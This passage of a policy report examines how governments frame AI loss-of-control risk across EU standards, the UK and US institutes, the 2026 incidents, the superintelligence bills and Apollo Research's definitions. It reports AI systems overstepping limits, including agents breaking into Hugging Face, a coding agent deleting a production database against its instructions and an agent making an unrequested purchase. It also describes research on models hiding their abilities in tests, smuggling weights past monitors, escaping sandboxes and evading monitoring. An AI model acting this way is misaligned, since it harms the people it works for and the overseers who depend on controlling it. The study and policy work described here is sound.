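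General-purpose models were not part of the 2023 request. The Code's drafters described it as a possible bridge until a harmonized standard for these models exists, so European standards have yet to settle how to treat loss of control in frontier AI. That standard could adopt the Code's list. The civil-society signatories disliked that prospect because of what the list omitted. People worried about loss of control have a different reason for concern, because a committee seeking consensus might reopen a decision that a few appointed experts made.

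Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. Smaller organizations can find it hard to pay for years of meetings. Torchio and Goodger note that the Observatory also found industry had privileged access to the Commission during work on the Code. Corporate influence alone therefore can't explain why the two processes treated loss of control so differently. The kind of company involved may matter more. Only a handful of firms build frontier models, while a general AI standards committee also serves banks, manufacturers and software suppliers, for whom a model that copies itself is a remote problem.

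AI agents are starting to change which risks standards work covers. Galdon Clavell and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the major regulations predate the use of AI as agents, and they made agents one of the ten categories in their own list of risks. NIST had asked for public comments on agent security in January 2026. Its request described deliberately corrupted models and agents that attackers hijack with instructions hidden in ordinary data. It also mentioned models that pursue misaligned objectives with no attacker involved, which the final definitions in NIST's 2024 profile had left out.

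The agency followed this in February with an initiative on standards for AI agents, including ways to identify an agent and limit what it may do. This is close to what Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping, since a control problem enters through the established field of computer security. Such standards could make escapes rarer and easier to trace. But an agent with valid credentials that stays within its permissions could still be working toward a goal nobody gave it, and a standard on permissions does not cover how developers can detect this.

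## Safety institutes and their change of remit

Governments set up AI safety institutes partly to do the research that standards depend on, such as working out how to detect hidden goals in AI. The two best-known institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation four months later. If framing AI risk as a present hazard displaces long-range work, the effect should be visible in what these institutes study and fund. The British institute gave up its responsibility for bias but expanded its alignment research. The American center has published less and has kept closer to present hazards.

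### Britain's plan in 2023

The Bletchley summit concentrated on misuse and loss of control. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* acknowledged wider societal risks but pointed to work already under way on other harms at bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. The institute that Britain launched at the summit had a broader remit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and proposed four areas for its early evaluations:

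- dual-use capabilities, which could help people carry out cyberattacks, acquire weapons or spread disinformation
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy
- system safety and security, mainly how well safeguards hold up against people trying to break them
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene

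In the foreword, the minister quoted the mathematician I. J. Good on the value of sometimes taking science fiction seriously, and promised to move the discussion away from the speculative and "towards the scientific and empirical". The preference for measurable evidence therefore predates the security label. The institute was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe.

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, was joining to lead its work on societal impacts, which were part of its remit.

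### The new name and its critics

Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) listed the risks the new name was meant to reflect: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

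Kyle ended the letter with a long-term concern. Citing Bengio's international report, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He added that nobody knew how serious these risks were, but that the country must not ignore them.

Officials have given conflicting accounts of how much changed. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day as the letter, described the institute's priorities as the ones its staff had "always focussed on". In December the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* of a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit". The OECD's policy database entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), instead describes a broader mandate covering both safety and security. The 2023 plan already covered both, so the mandate didn't broaden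 in that way. The plan also listed bias and discrimination for early evaluation, so leaving them out was a real change, at least on paper.

Kyle answered that other parts of his department dealt with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects people and society, doubted that the government still had a plan and asked who would do the work. He cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. In July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap Kyle's former department and redistribute its functions, which made his question harder to answer. MLex's *UK shifts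 AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office.

Heidy Khlaaf (2025) of the AI Now Institute welcomed signs that the security institute might investigate the use of frontier AI in defense, because these models have security flaws and can leak sensitive training data. But she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could clear such systems for use before they were ready, and she wanted evaluations kept separate from industry partnerships.

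The institute's later research contradicts Meyer (2025), who went further in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* and concluded that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the potential for "AI running amok". That conclusion implied that the security label had displaced long-range work as well as the work on bias.

### What the institute studied next

Within weeks of the change, the AI Security Institute was hiring researchers for its control and alignment teams, whose work it described as countering loss of control. In May 2025 it published *Our Research Agenda*, which the table compares with the 2023 plan.

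| Subject | 2023 plan | May 2025 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Early evaluation area | Separate programs on cyber misuse and dual-use science |
| Other crime | Little mention | New program on criminal misuse |
| Manipulation and psychological effects | Part of societal impacts | Program on human influence |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of societal impacts | No program |
| Privacy | Part of societal impacts | No program |
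| Economic disruption and overreliance on AI | Mentioned in the foreword or not at all | Part of a new program on societal resilience |
| Loss of control | Early evaluation area | Program on autonomous systems, plus control and alignment teams |

The three groups working on loss of control take different approaches. Researchers on autonomous systems measure whether a model could escape control. They built 50 tasks that test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model tries to smuggle out another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, and a separate AI system watches for suspicious behaviour.

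The control team assumes that a model may have bad goals and looks for ways to prevent it from acting on them, such as restricting its access or having other models monitor it. Suppose a company wants to show that an AI agent working on its internal systems won't leak secrets. On the institute's approach, the company would have to support three claims:

1. Testers playing the attacker drew out the model's full ability to steal data.
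2. The safeguards work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.
3. The company's estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

The institute calls such a structured argument a safety case. When it published the agenda, frontier companies used only minimal safeguards of this kind, and the institute did not expect them to work against much more capable systems.

The alignment team works on the distant risk. Its initial aim is to keep AI systems honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence" (AGI means AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people). It looks for mathematical proofs that a system will have some property, such as honesty, if its training has converged, meaning that it has settled on a stable result. Experiments then have to show that the training does converge.

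One method under study is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can assess answers too complicated to check directly. However, a dishonest system can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute it. The AI Security Institute was optimistic about solving this problem, though perhaps only under strict assumptions. In a more detailed explanation of its plans, the institute's alignment team wrote that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI".

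The institute works on proofs about superintelligence, which it would have no reason to do if it studied only hazards people can observe now. Its staff may find this research easier to defend because the institute's other programs deal with fraud and hacking, but the agenda presents alignment as a problem worth solving in its own right.

### Money, staff and publications

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund for outside researchers, with about £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quoted the government as calling alignment "one of the most urgent technical challenges of our time". By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had made its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard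 AI development* promised a second round that summer.

The second round did not happen as planned, and the AI Security Institute later announced in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The £27 million also overstates Britain's own spending on alignment, because the backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, charities and several companies. Two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, make models that the institute tests. Alignment research did attract substantial new money under the security label, but the fund is not yet evidence of a lasting commitment.

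The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. These totals do not show how much of its effort goes to alignment, but its publications give a rough idea. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists about 40 posts between January and late October 2026. Their titles and summaries suggest that roughly a quarter concern alignment, control or models acting against instructions, and about a fifth concern AI's usefulness for hacking or for defending against it. Some posts, such as one on models that cheated in hacking tests, could belong to either group.

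In March, the institute released a benchmark for measuring whether AI agents can break out of sandboxes. The next month it published an update on testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. A report in May examined how well today's methods of overseeing AI would work as models improve. By July, a team was attacking the monitoring systems that companies use on their own models, to find out how easily an AI system could get past them.

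None of the titles or summaries mentions bias or discrimination. The same is true of the 2024 posts, published before the institute was renamed, which mostly cover model testing, safety cases and partnerships. This gives some support to Kyle's claim that priorities had not changed much. The institute may have given up a stated responsibility for bias more than an active research program. But short summaries can leave out smaller studies, and Meyer noted that the institute had invited grant applications on how AI might reinforce social biases in transport or emergency services. Ending that invitation removed a possible source of funding for such research.

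The institute continued its other research on AI's effects on society. Its study of AI persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, had over 76,000 participants. In 2026 the institute published research on how much AI raises productivity at work and on chatbots' tendency to flatter users.

### The American center

The American institute began inside NIST after the 2023 executive order on AI. In late 2024, it and the British institute jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The American institute had much smaller resources than the British one, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024.

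Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced in June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center would be the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. It would also assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks", for which the announcement listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples but didn't mention loss of control.

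The word "demonstrable" sets a stricter condition than Kyle's letter did. Kyle asked his institute to take account of risks whose extent nobody yet knew. An American official who wanted to study a model's long-term goals would first have to argue that the danger was demonstrable, which might require the research the official wanted to do.

The center's best-known early evaluation, published in the fall of 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In July 2026 the center and the British institute jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. These tests address security and competition with China and offer little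 information about how to align a more capable system.

The center returned to part of the control problem in January 2026, when it issued the NIST request for comments on agent security, which also covered misaligned models. The White House's AI Action Plan, published a week before Britain launched its alignment fund, had recommended a research program on understanding, controlling and strengthening AI systems. It also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The American government, like the British, thus removed some present harms from its official AI agenda while increasing its support, at least in principle, for research related to control.

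This record is consistent with other work having displaced long-range work at the American center, but it can't establish that this happened. The center's predecessor lasted little more than a year and, like the center, tested models mainly for dangerous capabilities, so there is no earlier alignment research program to compare against.

### Singapore and the international network

Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia still called their institutes AI safety institutes in 2026. But the network through which the institutes cooperate had by then changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont presented the change as a shared commitment to evidence. It probably also made cooperation easier for an American administration that disliked the word "safety".

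The network has mostly worked on what its members can measure now. An exercise in July 2025 tested how AI agents handled sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Representatives met in Seoul a year later to work on good practice in evaluation. This cooperation can improve the tests people would use for loss of control, but it doesn't commit any member to studying that risk.

Singapore offers a useful contrast because it gave loss of control a clear place without calling the whole subject security. It hosted more than 100 contributors from 13 countries in May 2026 to agree on priorities for research. They came from Chinese and American companies, universities, and the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, but the list includes nobody from the American center. The resulting document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, groups its priorities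 into seven policy areas:

- cyber misuse
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify
- loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development

Loss of control also has its own section on risk assessment. The contributors argue that it has become a practical problem for testing, because some models recognize tests and may hide their abilities. They describe these new behaviors as early warnings of loss of control, so officials can now examine evidence for a long-range concern. They want evaluations that still work on such models, clear limits on dangerous behavior, and ways to check the AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI.

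The document also suggests that risks don't always compete for the same resources. On child safety, the contributors consider the science "comparatively mature" and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards. Loss of control needs much more basic research. A government could therefore require companies to filter abuse images out of training data and also pay scientists to study alignment, with fairly little overlap between the two budgets. The two tasks would overlap more in staffing, since both need some people who understand frontier models.

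None of the seven areas deals with discrimination or job losses. This may be because the contributors limited themselves to technical research on general-purpose AI. The choice of people may also have mattered. The steering committee included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have all warned for years about losing control of advanced AI, and staff of Tegmark's Future of Life Institute helped coordinate the writing. The contributors took part as individuals, so the document is better evidence of what specialists agree on than of what governments will fund.

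### Protection or narrowing

The timing makes it plausible that the security label protected alignment research from political attack. By February 2025 President Trump had rescinded the 2023 executive order, and Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that he was not there "to talk about AI safety". Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the summit's closing statement. Yet within six months the British government was openly raising money for alignment, in language that suited the new name. In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute asked applicants how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", and how to design systems that would not attempt them.

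Alignment research was already growing before the change, which weakens this reading. In August 2024 the institute was planning safety cases for models more advanced than any then in existence, with loss of control as a main concern. The work might have expanded just as quickly under the old name. Kyle gave national security and public expectations as his reasons for the new name, and didn't present it as cover for anything. Singapore also brought specialists together on loss of control without the label, although it did not face the same political pressure as Britain.

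The less favorable reading is that the label narrowed what governments could ask. Testing a model's knowledge of weapons or hacking can show what might happen if the wrong person used it, but not who loses out when an employer or a police force uses it as intended. Under Kyle's instructions, the British institute would no longer focus on that question. Khlaaf's warning is also relevant, because an institute that works closely with defense scientists and depends on companies for access may find it hard to recommend that the government not use a system at all. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

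The evidence supports both readings for different risks. Loss of control gained policy attention because officials could describe it as a security threat. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named it among the dangers that ministers would consider under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Alex Sobel had tried to amend in March. The government would also examine how companies could report near misses. These were plans to consider measures, so Britain still had no legal duty covering loss of control. Alignment had reached funding, one of the five steps of uptake, without first becoming a duty.

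Bias received less attention because it was harder to present as a threat to national security. Privacy had a place in the 2023 plan but no program of its own in 2025, and misinformation also received less attention in the United States. But fraud and child sexual abuse gained attention in Britain because they are crimes, and the research team on manipulation remained. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given on the day of the October announcement, Narayan (2026) referred to crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and took credit for banning the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Both topics could be presented as matters of public protection.

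Supporters of the distraction argument can fairly point out that the British institute dropped discrimination from its remit shortly before research on superintelligence gained millions of pounds. But there is little sign that the institute did so to fund that research. Kyle set bias aside in favor of weapons and crime, and the alignment fund came later, with much of its support from outside the British government.

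## Incidents and public warnings as tests of framing

Britain and the United States renamed their safety institutes in 2025, when AI had done little that officials felt they had to respond to. Three events in 2026 changed that. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model was unusually good at hacking. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, several Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Comparing what officials said and did before and after each event gives a rough test of which framing gains support when the news changes.

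### What a before-and-after comparison can show

If officials who had ignored loss of control began proposing rules on it soon after the break-in, and cited the break-in as their reason, the event probably had some effect. The inference is weaker if they were already moving toward such rules, or if something else in the same weeks could have prompted them. There is also no comparison group, because the news reached every country.

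Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed federal tests for loss of control in September 2025. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), opens by listing AI's risks to national security and public safety alongside those to civil liberties and labor markets. That December, a British minister acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence in a written answer to UK Parliament, but added that people must take its possible development seriously. A month later, a peer asked the government to recognize an "extinction threat to humanity" and prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain, according to the debate record on Parallel Parliament (2026).

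In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed halting data center construction until Congress passed AI safeguards. His bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), opens with experts' warnings of "catastrophic consequences". His office also pointed out in its announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had said they would favor slowing down if others did the same.

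### April: a model too good at hacking

Anthropic limited Mythos to selected customers because of its apparent ability to get past ordinary cybersecurity at banks, companies and government agencies. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's April 16 roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Many of the lawmakers were worried about the disclosure, but they also asked about sexual images made with AI, federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, the use of AI in the war with Iran, and energy consumption.

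Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill us. Even so, he wanted the federal government to invest heavily in AI safety research.

The discussion therefore covered both news of a present hazard and a question about the survival of humanity. But the subcommittee's title suggests that Mythos wasn't the reason for the meeting, and a roundtable produces no binding commitments.

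The White House acted two months later, in narrower terms. Its June order on early government access to models has "innovation and security" in the title. The Commerce Department also forced Anthropic to take two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Scribner (2026) reports in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* that Mythos came back in a limited form once it had more safeguards. The forced takedown, which was about hacking, was the most forceful official response to any of the year's events.

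### July: agents outside their test

After the break-in, the companies acted before Congress did. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to set up a coordinated way to slow risky jumps in capability. OpenAI later rewrote its safety rules, adding stronger monitoring and security, as Scribner notes.

The most far-reaching response in Congress came from Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. On September 3, they announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules.

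*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, relied heavily on the break-in. It mentioned similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta and quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective". It also cited the companies' promises to stop development if safety fell behind. Sanders concluded that Congress should forbid systems "that humanity cannot fully control".

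Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

### September: warnings of extinction

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Another colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

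Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. Ted Lieu, who had earlier wanted to know what harm Congress was trying to stop, was promoting a bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to build in a human-operated "kill switch". Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, referred to legislation on "catastrophic risks" (Reuters, 2026, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*).

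Other officials dismissed the warnings. President Trump said he wasn't concerned about extinction. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reported that Pentagon officials described the alarm as a recurring panic. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine "their credibility". The lawmaker still liked the idea of a select committee because it would save other committees' staff from learning about AI.

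House leaders scheduled nothing on extinction. The House had four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a bill on data centers. Campaigners for rules on current societal harms were also active in Britain. Within a week of Coxon's post, Parliament's joint committee on human rights asked for a comprehensive AI law and a new oversight regime, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). Such a committee report usually takes months, so the warnings can't have prompted it, but they didn't displace it.

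Trump also adopted the campaigners' term. In a speech to the United Nations on September 22, he said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, and that whoever won superintelligence would win. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered the speech alongside the bill, which appeared the next day. Sanders and Trump were both talking about the most powerful AI anyone could build, but Trump treated it as a prize.

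### Two bills to ban superintelligence

The British bill came first. Alex Sobel introduced it on September 8 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an ordinary MP make a short speech for a new law. The table compares a draft of the British bill (ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*) with the sponsors' summary of the American one (Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

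| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | AI that can seriously damage national security by neutralizing or getting around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
| Abilities treated as precursors | Include automating AI research, helping to design weapons, deceiving people and subverting shutdown commands | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without real human direction |
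| Longest prison term | 20 years | Life |
| International aim | Agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere | An agreement to prohibit superintelligence |
| Position in December 2026 | Before the Senate as S. 5493, with little chance in a Republican Congress | Introduced, with a second reading set for November 13, but opposed by the government |

The American definition is broader than the usual one, because a system that only matched people would count.

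Both bills try to forbid something that doesn't exist yet, so both depend on abilities that people can look for now. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that the American bill would therefore outlaw products already on sale. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. It would ban developing, funding, possessing or deploying a system with even one of them, and its criminal penalties also cover recklessness. The sponsors themselves have said that current models can hack into computers and automate AI research, which are both on the list.

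The bill's text strongly supports that objection, though the sponsors may not mind. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, but it would stop the most advanced development, which is its purpose.

Under the American bill, possessing a model that can break into another company's systems by itself would be an offence. Under ControlAI's British draft, a company would not be guilty just for having such a model, but deliberately training it to hack much better could count as helping to develop superintelligence. The British draft would also make it an offence to work intentionally toward automated AI research, so leading laboratories would have to give up work they already do.

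In the five steps of uptake, superintelligence has a name, a definition and proposed duties in both countries, but only in drafts. The American bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Stan reported that the letter supporting Sobel's bill in Britain asked the prime minister to build "a coalition of the willing" and use the country's G20 presidency to seek a treaty. A ban in one country would do little about superintelligence built elsewhere, so both bills call for an international agreement.

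### The marketing charge

Critics, including a few of the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed, already suspected that talk of extinction helps the companies that build AI, and the year's events gave them more reason to. Announcing that a model is too good at hacking for general sale also advertises it, and in April outsiders mostly had to rely on Anthropic's own account of what Mythos could do. By September the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some investors thought it could be worth $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

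The charge fits Coxon badly. He resigned after four months and gave up his equity to speak publicly, and people tend to believe a warning more when the speaker gives something up to make it. It is hard to know how much he gave up, though, because four months is a short time to have earned much equity. A safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind took a different kind of risk by endorsing the Sanders bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Their endorsements are unlikely to have been marketing, since the bill threatens prison for people who do their companies' work.

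A reputation for danger can also cost a company sales. The Commerce Department showed as much in June, when it took Anthropic's models offline.

After Anthropic researchers warned of extinction, a company spokesperson promised to keep testing models for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and to discuss the pace of releases with the rest of the industry, IT之家 reported. The company used the present-hazard framing instead of repeating the warnings about extinction, which is some evidence against the view that it uses extinction as a sales pitch.

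Executives may sometimes gain from alarming statements, but a warning that helps sell a product can still be true. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence than anyone's motives, because Hugging Face is a separate company and disclosed the attack before OpenAI did.

### Several causes at once

The September warnings can't have produced either bill. Sanders and Casar announced theirs five days before Coxon's post, and Sobel introduced his on the same day. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported at lunchtime that British officials had already decided not to support Sobel's bill. The warnings could still have increased support for the bills. The letter of September 11 from more than 70 British lawmakers may not be a sign of this, because Sobel wrote that over 125 parliamentarians already backed ControlAI's call for binding rules, and the signatories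 could all have come from that group.

The break-in is more likely to have influenced the American bill, since the sponsors cite it at length. It probably gave them a stronger argument and better timing. But it can't be why Sanders wanted to stop AI development, because he had already tried to do so in March.

Before the election, Sanders told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". Cappelletti reported that possible 2028 presidential candidates were hurrying to publish AI plans, and many Democrats told Solender that they would take up the subject in 2027 if they won a majority. Statements made eight weeks before a vote are weak evidence that politicians have changed their minds, particularly when the other party controls the agenda and the speakers won't have to follow up with legislation.

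Britain had the same news but no national election that autumn, and its politicians also became more interested in advanced AI, so the American midterms can't be the whole explanation. But the two countries are not independent tests. ControlAI campaigns in both and, according to Out-Law, is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

The events also came too close together to separate their effects. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced his bill, and Xi Jinping was visiting Washington in the week Sanders published it. A lawmaker who called for action on September 10 may have been responding to Coxon, the break-in, the new model or worried voters. A better test would review each member's public statements from before April, then count how many members first mentioned loss of control after each event. Members with no earlier record on the subject would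 be the most informative, since Sanders and Sobel had already made up their minds.

### Credible danger or security problem

The incidents could have persuaded officials that the distant danger was real, or led them to treat the part they could see as a security problem and leave the rest unaddressed.

There is some evidence of persuasion. Sanders and Casar used a break-in that hurt nobody to argue for a ban on systems far more capable than the ones involved. Lieu's kill switch addresses control directly. Mansfield (2026) reported in October, in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, that the Welsh MP Ben Lake had called for an international agreement and limits on superintelligent AI. By November, according to Davies, Lake was telling colleagues that "we owe it to future generations to act while we still can", an appeal that is unusual in present-hazard framing.

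The opposing evidence comes mostly from governments, which have more power than individual legislators. Figueiredo reported that the British government was already "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks when it rejected Sobel's ban in September. A month later, the government said it would consider loss of control under a cybersecurity bill. The measures that took effect in Washington were the access scheme and the export controls, and no government adopted a rule that depends on what AI might become.

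However, advocates worried about long-range risks chose security terms before there was any break-in to describe. The incidents made those terms easier to believe. In March, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* described superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Sobel went further in a September speech, saying that superintelligent AI would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that Britain needed to "take back control", a slogan from the campaign to leave the EU.

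Alignment research gained little from either response. The sponsors' list of the American bill's provisions includes a new department, inspections and the destruction of any superintelligence, but no program to research how to make one safe. A ban that works removes the need for alignment, but the problem remains if the ban fails or another country builds the system first. At the April roundtable, the only person who asked for research money was Atkinson, who didn't expect AI to kill anyone.

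By November, Casar was seeking more limited legislation. He posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement, or AI that designs better AI) the day after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic. The study estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. Reason reported that Casar then proposed a "skinny bill" on self-improvement for the next Congress and thought some Republicans might support it. The proposal still concerned a future loss of control, but this time it followed an estimate of the effects of what one company was already doing.

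## Whether named risks became usable requirements

A ban on recursive self-improvement would work only if an official could tell when a company had begun it. Similarly, to enforce rules on loss of control, an inspector needs an agreed definition, a test, a threshold for the result, and a response that the company must make when a model crosses the threshold. If lawmakers name loss of control but omit these requirements, critics can fairly say that they neglected the risk, but they may also have omitted them because nobody knew how to write them. The text of the law would be the same in either case.

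### A name without a shared meaning

Apollo Research argued in November 2025 that policymakers were acting on loss of control without a shared understanding of the term. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who wrote its full report, looked for a definition in other industries but found little help. The term can mean a vehicle swerving off the driver's intended path in car safety, and a runaway chain reaction or a lost radioactive source in the nuclear industry.

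Definitions in AI policy conflict too. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's production database, although its user had told it to change nothing. Whether that was a loss of control depends on the text:

| Definition | Does the deletion count? |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Yes, on a literal reading |
| International AI Safety Report: AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | No, because people easily regained control |
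| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill: the list includes AI that "behaves contrary to its instruction" | Probably |

Stix and colleagues doubted that the Code's drafters meant to include such small failures, because the Code deals with risks that could significantly affect the EU market. Still, a company has to choose an interpretation before it can design a test, and one signatory could log every disobeyed instruction while another looked only for signs of a catastrophe.

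To narrow the meaning, Stix and colleagues turned from definitions to scenarios. In 130 works they found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the cost. They used these to separate their three degrees, which run from minor mishaps to human extinction:

- Deviation: a user told OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it went ahead and bought the product.
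- Bounded loss of control: in one published scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People take the systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow.
- Strict loss of control: an AI system that set off a nuclear war would belong here if the nuclear winter that followed ended agriculture and nobody survived. If the bombing stayed within one region, the same failure would be bounded.

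Stix and colleagues drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for cyberattacks on data. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None was a deviation, so they concluded that the term "loss of control" shouldn't cover deviations.

These degrees classify events by their outcome, so they are more useful to an inquiry afterward than to a regulator who has to act at the start. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was probably a deviation, judged by its cost, so it wouldn't count as loss of control, although many observers described it as the first real case. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

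They define persistence, or how hard the harm is to stop, separately from severity, but they used the same cost estimate to measure both. A model that copied itself onto servers around the world and then did nothing expensive would be very hard to stop, yet it would rank low on persistence.

Apollo Research wants different legal duties for each degree of failure, so that governments neither overreact to small failures nor underprepare for serious ones. That would require tests that show which degree of failure a model might cause. Stix and colleagues found no agreement on which abilities a model would need, which smaller skills make up those abilities, or at what level they become dangerous. They therefore recommended limiting a model's tools and permissions instead.

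### What public tests measured in 2025

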